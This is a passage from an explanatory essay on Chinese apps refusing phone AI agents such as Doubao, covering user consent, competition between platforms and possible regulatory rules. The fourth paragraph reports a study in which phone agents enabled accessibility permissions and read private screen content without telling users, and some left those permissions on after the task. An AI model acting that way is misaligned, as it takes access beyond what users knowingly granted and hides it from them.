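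Researchers could measure steering in purchases much as regulators could measure it in AI answers, by repeating a request many times and comparing what the assistant picks. They would also have to record which app a phone assistant opened first, because that settles much of the choice. They should test the assistant as installed on the phone rather than the underlying model, since a maker can add instructions or commercial terms.

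### The user's helper and the app's rules

Tom could hand his phone to Maya and ask her to order dinner. No delivery company would claim a right to stop her or to make her read the advertisements first, because the account and the phone are Tom's and he is paying. On this view, an assistant should be treated the same way. A right to refuse helpers would also do the most harm to the people who need them most, including those who can't easily see or touch a screen. It would also let a shop block an assistant that compares its prices with other shops' prices.

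The app company can answer that Maya is one person, while the company behind Doubao could operate millions of accounts, learn the prices and rankings of every service it visits, and use them to compete. When the assistant makes a mistake, the customer will complain to the delivery company. The phone's owner also can't consent for everyone affected. If Tom lets an assistant read his chats, it reads what Maya wrote, and a player who lets software play a game spoils it for the opponents.

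Consent on the phone can also be weaker than it appears. Sacks describes a Chinese research institute's study of six smartphones with AI agents. The study found that the agents turned on accessibility permissions, which are designed for people with disabilities, and could read private screen content without telling the user. Some phones switched the permissions off after the task, but others left them on after using them to hail a ride.

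An app has the strongest case for refusing an assistant when the refusal protects someone else, for example by stopping the assistant from reading other people's messages or moving a customer's money without confirmation. Its case is weakest for searches and price comparisons, where a refusal mostly protects the app's own ranking. Users also lose most from a refusal there, since comparing shops by hand is tedious.

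A workable rule might let apps require an assistant to identify itself, as SAEP does on the phone, and block it from pages that expose other people's information or accept payment. In return, an app that admits one company's assistant would have to admit others on the same terms. Meituan could turn down screen automation altogether, but it couldn't offer functions to WeChat's AI and withhold them from Doubao. An app could still comply on paper by setting conditions that only its partner can meet, which is what Google's competitors fear from its certification program on Android.

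China's government had not settled the matter by autumn 2026. Sacks heard in Beijing in December 2025 that regulators were watching how the phone was used before deciding whether to intervene. In October 2026, according to 快科技's *央视评豆包手机遭上百款App拒绝* (2026), the state broadcaster CCTV called the refusals an inevitable clash for the industry and said that common standards were needed, but did not say who should write them. Tencent and ByteDance both use draft standards that suit their own interests.
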